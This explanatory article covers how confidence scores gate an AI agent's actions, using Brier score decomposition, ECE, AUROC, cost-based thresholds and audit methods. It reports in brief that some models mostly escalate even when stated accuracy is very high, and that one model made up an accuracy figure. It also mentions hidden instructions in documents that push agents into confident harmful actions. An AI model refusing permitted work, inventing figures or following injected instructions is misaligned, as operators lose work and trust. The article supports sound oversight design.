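# Clipped and recalibrated model confidence: what it does to gates that decide whether an AI may act

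## Confidence scores, action gates and the Murphy decomposition

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that writes text and also takes actions, such as sending emails, editing files, quoting prices and calling other programs. Many developers put a gate between the agent and those actions. The agent proposes an action, and some procedure attaches a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the proposal is to be correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the gate lets the action through. Otherwise, it stops the action or passes it to a person.

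Gating an AI's actions on its confidence is now ordinary engineering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which an agent escalates to a human if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action costs more than the agent may spend alone. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) adds that an agent without an explicit gate still makes this choice implicitly, since every tool call or committed change is a decision to go ahead without asking. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares price quotes for business customers, has an explicit gate. It puts each decision to a language model as a multiple-choice question and computes confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. If confidence is too low, the system tries again with longer reasoning, and if it is still too low, a salesperson decides. The thresholds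 are the smallest at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions in a validation set were wrong.

Engineers often change the procedure's scores before the gate uses them. They may clamp the scores, which replaces every score outside some range with the nearest end of the range (a clamp at the top only is a ceiling). They may also round the scores or recalibrate them. Recalibrating means fitting a map on past cases with known outcomes so that the new scores match observed accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, divides the model's logits (the raw numbers behind its probabilities) by one fitted constant.

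Some of these changes don't affect the gate's decisions. Others move scores across the threshold, so the gate allows too many or too few actions until someone adjusts the threshold. The damaging ones give good and bad actions the same score, so no threshold can separate them. To tell which has happened, an auditor has to measure how much information the scores contain separately from how high or low they are. Weather forecasters developed a method for this decades ago, the Murphy decomposition, which applies to agents without modification.

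### Where the scores come from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token given the ones before it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct. There are four main ways to construct that probability.

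The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask a model for one. A developer can prompt the model to state its confidence as a number or a verbal grade, or use a separate call to have a model judge the finished answer. A developer with access to token probabilities can average the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, or compare the probabilities of a few fixed options, as *LoMASA* does. Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the score. A developer with graded answers can train a small predictor of correctness on either the model's internal activations or the text of the question and answer alone.

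The decomposition applies to all four in the same way. It requires only a log of past cases, with the score each one received and whether it turned out correct.

### The Brier score

Suppose the log holds $N$ past actions. Action $i$ had score $s_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the action was correct and 0 if it was not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

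A lower Brier score is better. Confidence scores of 1 for every correct action and 0 for every incorrect one give a Brier score of 0, and a confidence score of 0.5 for every action gives 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

The formula comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to score rain forecasts in a way that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. He summed the squared differences over both possible outcomes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. His worked example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts score 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and gave a 30% chance of rain every time would score 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale).

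In a longer series of 85 forecasts, Brier also compared the stated probabilities with how often it rained. He warned that good agreement between the two does not show that the forecasts are useful, which is the problem that matters most for gates. One also has to know how often the forecaster used each probability, because the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, and a forecaster can achieve good agreement without making any of these.

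### Splitting the Brier score into three terms

Murphy (1973) expressed this warning mathematically in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. His derivation was long, but Prati and Johari (2026) give a short one in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. It starts by grouping the cases with equal scores, and the idea requires only school algebra.

Let the score take $K$ distinct values. Group $k$ contains the $n_k$ actions with score $s_k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of them were correct. Each correct action in the group adds $(1-s_k)^2$ to the sum and each incorrect one adds $s_k^2$, so the average within the group is

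$$a_k(1-s_k)^2 + (1-a_k)s_k^2 = (s_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity. The squared gap on the right is zero exactly when the score equals the group's accuracy, which is why Brier's forecasters had nothing to gain from hedging. The other term, $a_k(1-a_k)$, depends only on the mix of correct and incorrect answers in the group, so changing $s_k$ does not affect it.

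Averaging over the groups, with weights $n_k/N$, splits the Brier score into a part due to wrong numbers and a part due to mixed groups. According to Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, the meteorologist Sanders had already made this split in 1963. One more step remains. Write $\bar a$ for the base rate, the share of correct cases among all cases. The average variance inside the groups equals the total variance minus the variance between the groups:

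$$\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k) = \bar a(1-\bar a) - \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2$$

Putting the pieces together gives the decomposition:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a higher value is worse. A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are correct. A perfectly calibrated score has a reliability term of zero.

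Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the base rate. Higher is better because the term is subtracted. The scores $s_k$ do not appear in it and affect it only by determining which actions share a group. Resolution is at most the uncertainty term, and equals it only if every group is entirely correct or entirely incorrect.

The uncertainty term is the variance of the outcomes. The base rate fixes it, and no change to the scores can move it.

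Resolution is different from granularity, the number $K$ of distinct values. Granularity counts the places where moving a threshold changes which actions pass the gate. If someone randomly splits 200 actions that share a score into ten groups of 20, with scores of 0.600, 0.601, 0.602 and so on, granularity rises by nine but resolution stays the same, apart from chance fluctuations in the small groups.

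Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the same three-way split exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score.

### The terms as differences between Brier scores

A more practical way to read the three terms is due to Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. He compares three sets of forecasts for the same cases:

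- the issued forecasts, which for a gate are the scores as they stand;
- the recalibrated forecasts, which replace each score by the observed accuracy of its group;
- the base-rate forecast, which gives every case the same number, $\bar a$.

The reliability term is the Brier score of the issued forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones. It measures how much the score would improve if someone kept the same groups but corrected their numbers. Resolution is the Brier score of the base-rate forecast minus that of the recalibrated ones. It measures how much the corrected numbers improve on a forecast that uses no information about the individual case. The uncertainty term is the Brier score of the base-rate forecast. An auditor can therefore get all three terms by running the same Brier score function on the issued, recalibrated and base-rate forecasts.

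Zhu and Ebert, in guidance on forecast verification hosted by the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, write that statistical correction can in principle always make forecasts reliable but cannot improve their resolution. Recalibration can therefore fix a gate whose groups are well separated but have the wrong numbers, while a gate whose groups are badly separated needs a different score.

Siegert warns that the overall base rate is often too easy a baseline to beat. He analysed forecasts of European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, using a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. Resolution was 0.079 degrees when the baseline was the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 when the baseline used the previous summer's temperature. Similarly, if an agent handles easy file edits and hard price negotiations, a confidence score that only distinguishes between the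 two types of action will show resolution against the overall base rate, even though it can't help predict which negotiations will go wrong. Comparing the score with the base rate of each action type would reveal this.

### A log of 1,000 actions

A small invented log makes the terms concrete. An agent proposed 1,000 actions, and its confidence score took four values:

| Score | Actions | Correct | Accuracy | Distance from base rate |
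|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | −0.243 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | −0.043 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 0.95 | +0.107 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 198 | 0.99 | +0.147 |
| All | 1,000 | 843 | 0.843 | |

The base rate is 843 out of 1,000, or 0.843, so the uncertainty term is 0.843 × 0.157 = 0.1324. Every group's accuracy equals its score, so the reliability term is 0. For the resolution, square the distances in the last column and weight them by group size:

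$$0.2(0.243)^2 + 0.3(0.043)^2 + 0.3(0.107)^2 + 0.2(0.147)^2 = 0.0201$$

The 200 actions scored 0.60 contribute 0.0118 of the 0.0201 resolution, more than half. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0 − 0.0201 + 0.1324, which is 0.1122 when rounded only at the end.

The resolution is about 15% of the uncertainty term, which is its maximum. Even this is enough for a gate to be useful. A threshold of 0.90 lets through the 500 actions in the top two groups, of which 483 were correct. Coverage, the share of cases the gate lets through, is 50%. Accepted accuracy, the share of those cases that were correct, is 96.6%, against 84.3% with no gate. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort reviews take.

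### Perfect calibration with no information

If every score in the log is replaced by 0.843, calibration is still perfect, because exactly 84.3% of the actions are correct, and the reliability term is still 0. But all the actions are now in one group, whose accuracy is the base rate, so the resolution is 0. The Brier score rises from 0.1122 to 0.1324.

Because every action has the same score, 0.843, the gate cannot separate correct actions from incorrect ones. A threshold of 0.843 or lower lets through all 1,000 actions, including the 157 incorrect ones, and a higher threshold lets through none. Recalibration cannot help because the score is already calibrated. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) requires the discrimination term of any sensible decomposition to be zero when all forecasts are the same.

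The constant score matters because the most common measure of calibration cannot detect it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}\,|s_k - a_k|$$

When scores are continuous, analysts first sort them into bins, which adds complications. ECE uses the absolute values of the gaps that the reliability term squares, and it has no counterpart to resolution. The original log and the constant score both have an ECE of 0.

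ECE can also make a useful score look bad. Halving every score in the log, to 0.30, 0.40, 0.475 and 0.495, raises the ECE to 0.42, which would look alarming in any audit. But the groups are unchanged, so the resolution is still 0.0201, and a gate with its threshold at 0.45 lets through the same 500 actions as before. An auditor who ranked these scores by ECE would therefore prefer the useless constant to a score that doubling would make perfectly calibrated.

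Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested the constant score on a real image classifier. They measured the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images, used that number as the confidence for each of 40,000 others, and compared the result with standard recalibration methods. Temperature scaling reduced the classifier's ECE from 0.094 to 0.026, and the constant reduced it to 0.002. The constant didn't affect accuracy because it changed only the confidence. But the Brier score improved slightly under temperature scaling, from 0.227 to 0.220, and worsened to 0.275 under the constant. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential calibration papers that report little besides ECE and accuracy, and the constant would have ranked best on those two measures.

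In practice, some confidence scores vary only slightly around the base rate and have a low ECE as a result. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found this in the confidence that small language models state about their own answers, and compared it to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

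Alves and Vermeersch graded 10,705 answers from a small open model and compared several confidence scores for them, including a constant base-rate score as a reference. The constant had an ECE and a resolution of 0. The confidence that the model stated with its answers had an ECE of 0.07 and a resolution of only 0.012. A predictor trained on the model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.22 and a resolution of 0.064. ECE therefore ranks the constant first, the stated confidence second and the trained predictor last, which is the reverse of the correct order for a gate.

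Their table also shows that the Brier score can mislead when read on its own. The trained predictor and the constant tie at 0.16 because the predictor's reliability term, 0.07, almost completely cancels its resolution. The total looks like that of a score with no information, so anyone who reads only the total will miss a good score with a correctable fault.

### AUROC and resolution

Machine learning papers more often measure separation by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It is 1 when every correct case outranks every incorrect one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. The log has 843 × 157 = 132,351 pairs of a correct and an incorrect action, and the AUROC over these pairs is 0.787. The constant score ties every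 pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC and resolution both stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as halving them. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the ROC curve does not change under such a transformation, and so it ignores calibration. Resolution does not change because the transformation keeps the groups intact. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a close variant of the resolution term as an alternative to AUROC.

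AUROC and resolution can still give different results, because only AUROC depends on the order of the groups. Suppose a sign error in the code replaces each score $s$ by $1-s$. The most accurate group now scores 0.01 and the least accurate 0.40. The groups still have accuracies of 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, so the resolution is unchanged, but the AUROC falls to 0.213. Prati and Johari give the extreme example of a score that is 0 for every correct case and 1 for every incorrect one, which has the highest possible resolution.

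| Version of the score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.0201 | 0.1122 | 0.787 |
| Every score halved | 0.4215 | 0.1827 | 0.0201 | 0.2949 | 0.787 |
| Every score set to 0.843 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1324 | 0.500 |
| Every score reversed | 0.6860 | 0.5511 | 0.0201 | 0.6633 | 0.213 |

A gate with a threshold of 0.40 that received the reversed scores would let through only the 200 actions in the worst group and hold back all the better ones. Resolution misses this because, on Siegert's reading, it measures how useful the grouping is after each score has been replaced by its group's accuracy, which undoes the reversal. AUROC measures the order of the scores as the gate will use them. An auditor who sees good resolution and an AUROC below 0.5 should look for a bug.

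Resolution also differs from AUROC in that it depends on the proportion of cases that are correct. AUROC compares correct cases with incorrect ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Suppose the agent moves to harder work and makes five times as many errors, spread over the four scores in the same proportions as before. The scores rank cases no better than before, so the AUROC stays at 0.787, but the resolution rises from 0.0201 to 0.0688 because group accuracies can differ far more at a base rate of 52%. Resolution is therefore a fair way to compare two scores on the same log, but a poor way to compare one score across two logs with different base rates.

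## What a gate needs from a confidence score

AUROC and resolution summarise a score over its whole range, but a gate with one threshold only checks whether each action's score is above or below it. Whether a fault in the score matters therefore depends on where the threshold is, which depends on what correct and incorrect actions are worth.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a correct action gains $B$ (from here on a benefit, not the Brier score), an incorrect one loses $C$, and a stopped action gains and loses nothing. An action that is correct with probability $p$ then gains $pB - (1-p)C$ on average. This is positive when

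$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. It is 0.5 if an error loses as much as a success gains, and 0.9 if an error loses nine times as much. With $B=1$ and $C=50$, it is 50/51, or 0.980.

In the log of 1,000 actions, a threshold of 0.980 lets through only the 200 actions scored 0.99. The 198 correct ones gain 198 and the two errors lose 100, for a net gain of 98. A threshold of 0.90 would also let through the 300 actions scored 0.95. Their 285 successes would gain 285 but their 15 errors would lose 750, turning the net gain of 98 into a net loss of 367. Of the actions accepted at this lower threshold, 96.6% would be correct, which is too low when one error cancels 50 successes.

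Stopping an action usually has a cost, because a person then has to review it. In *Act or Escalate?*, escalating costs $c_\ell$, acting wrongly costs $c_w$, and acting correctly costs nothing, so the best threshold is $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. This is the same formula in different notation. A correct action saves one review, so $B = c_\ell$, and an incorrect action has the cost of the error minus that of the saved review, so $C = c_w - c_\ell$. A threshold of 0.980 therefore suits an agent whose errors cost 51 times as much as a review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses the same two costs in content moderation, where a second model estimates whether a language model's label is correct and the system either accepts the label or sends it to a person.

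Weather forecasters call the rule the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value* (Richardson) traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. A user can pay for protection against bad weather or risk a larger loss. The best policy is to protect whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of protection that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth buying when the probability exceeds 0.1.

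For a gate, an incorrect action corresponds to bad weather, and stopping the action corresponds to protecting against it. Stopping forgoes $B$, and an error leaves the operator $B+C$ worse off than a success would have, so the cost-loss ratio is $B/(B+C)$. In the example this is 1/51, or about 0.02. Ratios this low are common among people who use weather forecasts. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These ratios would give gate thresholds from 0.875 to 0.99.

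The formula assumes that the score is the true probability. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in the score shifts the effective threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. If every score is 0.03 too high, a gate set at 0.98 behaves like a gate set at 0.95 with accurate scores.

An operator who lets a model decide when to escalate has no reason to expect its threshold to fit the costs. *Act or Escalate?* gave eight language models prediction tasks such as loan approval and hotel cancellations, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for each case, and let them act or escalate. The fitted accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they mostly escalated even when the stated accuracy was very high. Teaching a model to weigh the costs is easier than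 getting a reliable probability from it. Fine-tuning one small model to write out the expected costs made nearly 100% of its decisions correct, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that number, the model made one up and was right about 84% of the time.

### Single thresholds, tiers and review budgets

A system can compare a score with one fixed threshold, use it to choose among several responses, or use it to rank cases so that reviewers see the most doubtful ones first. These uses depend on different properties of the score, so a change that ruins one may not affect another. The table shows the effects of four changes to the log. The last column assumes that reviewers can check 200 of the 1,000 actions and start with the lowest scores.

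| Change to the scores | ECE | Resolution | Gain at threshold 0.980 | Errors found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0201 | 98 | 80 |
| 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 merged at their joint accuracy, 0.806 | 0 | 0.0054 | 98 | about 39 |
| 0.95 and 0.99 merged at their joint accuracy, 0.966 | 0 | 0.0199 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.95 raised to 0.985 and 0.99 to 0.995 | 0.0115 | 0.0201 | −367 | 80 |
| Every score halved | 0.4215 | 0.0201 | 0 | 80 |

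A gate with one fixed threshold needs scores that separate groups at that threshold and are correctly scaled there. Merging the three lower groups removes almost three quarters of the resolution, but the gain is still 98 because all three were already below the 0.980 threshold. Merging the top two groups removes only 1% of the resolution but eliminates the entire gain, because the merged group is only 96.6% accurate and the gate has to block all of it. Raising the top two scores slightly leaves the resolution unchanged and produces an ECE of about 0.01, which would pass most audits. However, it also pushes the group with 95% accuracy over the threshold and turns the gain into a loss of 367.

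**Several tiers.** Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in charging stations. Four boundaries divide their confidence scores into five responses:

| Score | Response | Actions from the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Act and record it | 500 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Act and notify the operator | 0 |
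| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommend, and wait up to four hours for approval | 300 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Escalate with full context | 200 |
| Below 0.50 | Require a human expert | 0 |

Such a scheme needs a score with separation and a correct scale at every boundary, and with at least as many distinct values as there are tiers. The log's score takes only four values, so at least one of the five tiers would be empty wherever the boundaries were set. With these boundaries, two are empty.

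Each boundary also implies a judgement about what is at stake. The boundary at 0.85 separates acting from asking, and by the formula it is right if the harm from an error is about 5.7 times the benefit of not waiting for approval. The boundary at 0.90 only determines whether the operator gets a notification, so much less is at stake there.

Cherifi recalibrates the scores by temperature scaling and reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023. This is low, but ECE is an average over all scores, so it can stay low even if the narrow tier from 0.85 to 0.90 is badly calibrated. If a tenth of the cases were in that tier and their accuracy was 20 points below their scores, they would add only 0.02 to the ECE. The agents would then be acting without approval on cases where they were right about two thirds of the time. A tiered gate therefore needs an accuracy check within each tier.

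**Ranking for a limited review budget.** When reviewers can check a limited number of actions, only the order of the scores matters. The 200 actions with the lowest scores contain 80 of the log's 157 errors, while 200 actions picked at random would contain about 31. Halving all the scores or raising the top two wouldn't change which actions get reviewed. Ties matter only where the budget runs out. With 300 reviews, reviewers would check the 200 lowest-scoring actions and then have to pick arbitrarily 100 of the 300 actions scored 0.80.

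*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses similar distinctions to match metrics to decisions. It recommends AUROC when a budget of varying size limits how many cases get attention. When each case can be decided independently, it recommends net benefit (gains minus weighted losses) if the threshold is known, and the Brier score or a similar rule if the threshold is uncertain. Flores, Schiff and colleagues also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the general machine learning conference and the fairness conference, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it fits a gate only if $B$ and $C$ are equal. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score or a similar rule.

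### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score is an average of the losses from gates with different costs, although its formula contains no costs. If the total stakes $B+C$ are fixed at 1, a gate with threshold $\theta$ has $C=\theta$ and $B=1-\theta$. It loses $\theta$ when it lets an incorrect action through and forgoes $1-\theta$ when it stops a correct one. Dimitriadis and colleagues double both losses so that their average equals the Brier score exactly.

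Now take a correct action with the score $s$. Every gate with a threshold above $s$ stops it, and the sum of their losses is

$$\int_s^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = (1-s)^2$$

If the action is incorrect, every gate with a threshold below $s$ lets it through, and the sum is

$$\int_0^s 2\theta\,d\theta = s^2$$

These are the squared differences that the Brier score averages, so the Brier score equals the average loss of gates whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, if they all use the score unadjusted. Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy with showing in 1966 that, for weather forecasts, the average value over all cost-loss ratios equals the Brier skill score. That score is the fraction by which a forecast reduces the Brier score of the base-rate forecast.

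An average over all thresholds is a poor measure of one strict gate. Thresholds above 0.98 make up 2% of the range, and the loss from stopping a correct action is small there because $1-\theta$ is small. If every gate in that 2% stopped all 1,000 actions in the log, together they would contribute 0.0003 to a Brier score of 0.1122. Resolution has the same weakness because it is a difference between two Brier scores. Merging the top two groups therefore barely changes the total but removes the entire gain of the gate at 0.980.

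### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve plots the average loss per case against the threshold $\theta$, so lower is better. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced the plot and named it after similar diagrams that Murphy published in 1977. The height at 0.5 is the ordinary error rate. The area under the curve averages the loss over all thresholds and equals the Brier score.

For the log, merging the top two groups changes the curve only between 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.980, it raises the loss from 0.0292 to 0.0331. Merging the lower three groups changes the curve only between 0.60 and 0.95, so an auditor can quickly see which gates each change affects.

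If one score's curve is below another's at every threshold, the score with the lower curve is better, however a gate weighs wrongly allowed actions against wrongly blocked ones. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the same equivalence for predictions of any quantity's mean. Dimitriadis and colleagues found an example in solar flare forecasts, where the curve for the US agency NOAA was below the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold. When two curves cross, the better score depends on the threshold, so no single number can rank the two scores for every gate.

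In Richardson's example, European forecasts made five days ahead predicted whether more than 20 mm of rain would fall in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. Their Brier skill score was only 0.06, but some users with low cost-loss ratios could obtain around 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. An operator with a strict gate who relied on an average measure like this could reject a confidence score that works well at the one threshold that matters.

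A compromise is to average only over thresholds an operator might plausibly use, as Flores and colleagues do with a bounded Brier score. For thresholds between $a$ and $b$, an auditor clamps the scores to that range and computes their Brier score, subtracts the Brier score of the outcomes clamped in the same way, and divides by $b-a$. The result equals the average height of the Murphy curve over the range. (Flores and colleagues define the losses without the doubling, so their stated equality is off by a factor of 2, which doesn't affect comparisons.) Clamping does no harm here, because no threshold in the range separates the scores it merges.

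Merging the log's top two groups raises the bounded score for thresholds from 0.97 to 0.99 by 13%, from 0.0297 to 0.0337. It raises the ordinary Brier score by less than 0.2%.

Flores and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data. Doctors may offer a preventive drug to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds some threshold, and recommended thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. Of four risk models, one trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Within the recommended range, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

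The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives more weight to extreme thresholds, which makes it more sensitive to strict gates. But it becomes infinite if a case with a confidence of exactly 1 is incorrect. The Korean flare forecasts received an infinite score for such an error.

### What a transformation of the score can and cannot gain

Transforming a confidence score in any way cannot help a user who knows the true accuracy at every score, however that user weighs different errors. The user could compute the transformed score from the original and make the same decisions.

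Statisticians call this relation sufficiency. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) adapted it from Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. One forecaster is sufficient for another if someone could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second's predictions from the first's, using at most added randomness that does not depend on the outcome. A score is therefore sufficient for any clamped, rounded or recalibrated version of itself, and for a version with random noise added.

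Bröcker showed exactly how much resolution is lost. For the Brier score, let $a_k$ be the accuracy of an original group and $a'_k$ the accuracy of the merged group that contains it. Then

$$\text{resolution lost} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a'_k)^2$$

Merging the top two groups in the log gives a loss of $0.3(0.95-0.966)^2 + 0.2(0.99-0.966)^2$, or about 0.0002. The loss is never negative, and it is zero if the transformation keeps all groups separate or merges only groups of equal accuracy.

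This result applies only to functions of the score alone. Recalibration that also uses the type of action, such as separate maps for file edits and price negotiations, adds information and can increase resolution.

Sufficiency also leaves many pairs of scores unranked, because neither score is sufficient for the other. In one such pair, the version of the log with its lower three groups merged is better for the gate at 0.980, and the version with its top two groups merged is better for reviewers with a limited budget.

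Recalibration is useful because few gates behave like the ideal user. A gate with a threshold of 0.980 written into its code treats each score as an accurate probability. When the log's top two scores rise to 0.985 and 0.995, this gate loses 367, although the score contains as much information as before. Recalibration maps the two values back to 0.95 and 0.99 and restores the gain of 98. Richardson also recommends recalibrating weather forecasts, so that users with different costs can all rely on the stated probabilities without adjusting them.

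The operator could instead move the threshold to 0.99, which would stop the group at 0.985 and let through the one at 0.995. Flores and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated score amounts to recalibrating it and then applying the cost formula. For a single gate, the operator can use whichever method is more convenient. Recalibration is more practical for a tiered scheme or for several gates that share a score, because one map corrects the scale at every boundary. Neither method can restore the gain after the top two groups have merged.

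With a fixed threshold, a less informative score can work better than a more informative one. Merging the top two groups at 0.966 gains the gate nothing, but it avoids the loss of 367 that the inflated scores cause. The merged version also has a slightly better Brier score, 0.1124 against 0.1126 for the inflated one (lower is better). Bröcker warns that when scores are miscalibrated, better calibration can outweigh a loss of resolution. An auditor who sees the Brier score improve after a change should check whether resolution fell, because recalibrating the original score would have worked better still.

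### Approving risky actions

Some actions call for evidence that a confidence score does not contain. In its guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) says an agent's own confidence is useful when a human reviewer checks whether its recommendation is correct, since a low score suggests an error. AWS considers that confidence less useful when a reviewer decides whether to allow a high-risk action, and recommends signals from independent systems, including anomaly detection, policy checks and warnings that someone may have manipulated the request.

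AWS's reason is that an agent would not propose an action it thought was wrong. This is too strong as a general claim, because agents do propose actions with low confidence, and in the log those actions fail more often. A better reason is that past accuracy is measured mostly on ordinary requests. An attacker who hides instructions in a document may get an agent to propose a harmful action with high confidence, and the log would contain no sign of the danger. An agent may also lack permission to take an action that correctly answers a request.

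If an error does 10,000 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold formula gives 0.9999, and 1,000 logged actions are too few to show that any group of scores is that accurate. Cherifi's charging agents follow a separate rule for such cases, which bars them from operating high-voltage contactors, grid protection relays or emergency stops on their own, whatever the score.

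## How to measure resolution

An auditor can find out whether a change to the scores has destroyed information by computing the resolution before and after the change on the same past actions. The arithmetic is short, and most mistakes come from labelling the wrong cases or grouping the scores badly.

### Logging and labelling

The log should record the raw score of every proposed action, the score after each later step (recalibration, clamp, rounding), the gate's decision and, eventually, whether the action was correct. It has to store the raw score at full precision, because rounding it to a few decimals already changes it. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, computed confidence from the token probabilities of two models. Between 65% and 94% of the cases scored above 0.99, where rounding to four decimals gave many of them the same value.

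Labels are harder to get. The outcome of a passed action often becomes known without any effort, but nobody learns whether a stopped action would have been correct. An audit that uses only passed actions can badly understate the resolution. In the log of 1,000 actions, the 500 that pass a gate at 0.90 have a resolution of 0.0004, compared with 0.0201 for the full log, because the gate has removed the cases that the score separates best. The auditor therefore also needs a random sample of stopped actions, and people to judge, without seeing the scores, whether each would have been correct.

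The two samples can have different sizes if the auditor weights them. If reviewers label all 500 stopped actions but only 100 of the 500 passed ones, the raw average would put the base rate at about 76% instead of 84.3%. Counting each labelled passed action five times corrects this. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, show that the decomposition still holds with weights. Each group's share of the cases becomes its share of the total weight, and the accuracies become weighted averages. They needed weights for a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which some questions stayed open for days and others for months, and the organisers wanted every question to count equally.

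### Comparing versions on the same cases

The auditor then computes the decomposition for each version of the score and subtracts one version's terms from the other's. A paired bootstrap estimates how much of the difference in each term could be due to chance. The auditor draws as many cases as the sample holds, with replacement, computes both versions' terms on the drawn cases, and records the differences. After several thousand repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the recorded differences for a term is its 95% confidence interval.

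*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses this method with 10,000 resamples to compare language models' Brier scores on prediction-market questions. Some questions are harder than others, and pairing removes most of that variation by comparing two models' scores on the same question. The comparison covers only questions that both models answered, because unreadable answers were not spread randomly across the models and replacing them with 0.5 or a model's average would have biased the result. A gate's log has the same problem when the scoring call fails, so the auditor should count those cases separately.

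In *Foresight Arena*, a forecasting benchmark for AI agents, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score difference of 0.02 between an agent and the market requires about 350 resolved forecasts. A difference of 0.01 requires about four times as many.

The bootstrap assumes that cases are independent. If one task produces 20 actions that tend to fail together, the auditor should resample whole tasks instead of individual actions, or the interval will be too narrow.

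### Bins and the five-term decomposition

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all cases in a group have the same score. When nearly every case has its own score, analysts usually group the cases into bins, often ten of equal width. The terms then add up to the Brier score that would result if each case's score were replaced by the average score in its bin.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) worked out what is missing in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. Let $s_{kj}$ and $y_{kj}$ be the score and outcome of case $j$ in bin $k$, $\bar s_k$ the bin's average score and $a_k$ its accuracy. Then

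$$B = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} + \text{WBV} - \text{WBC}$$

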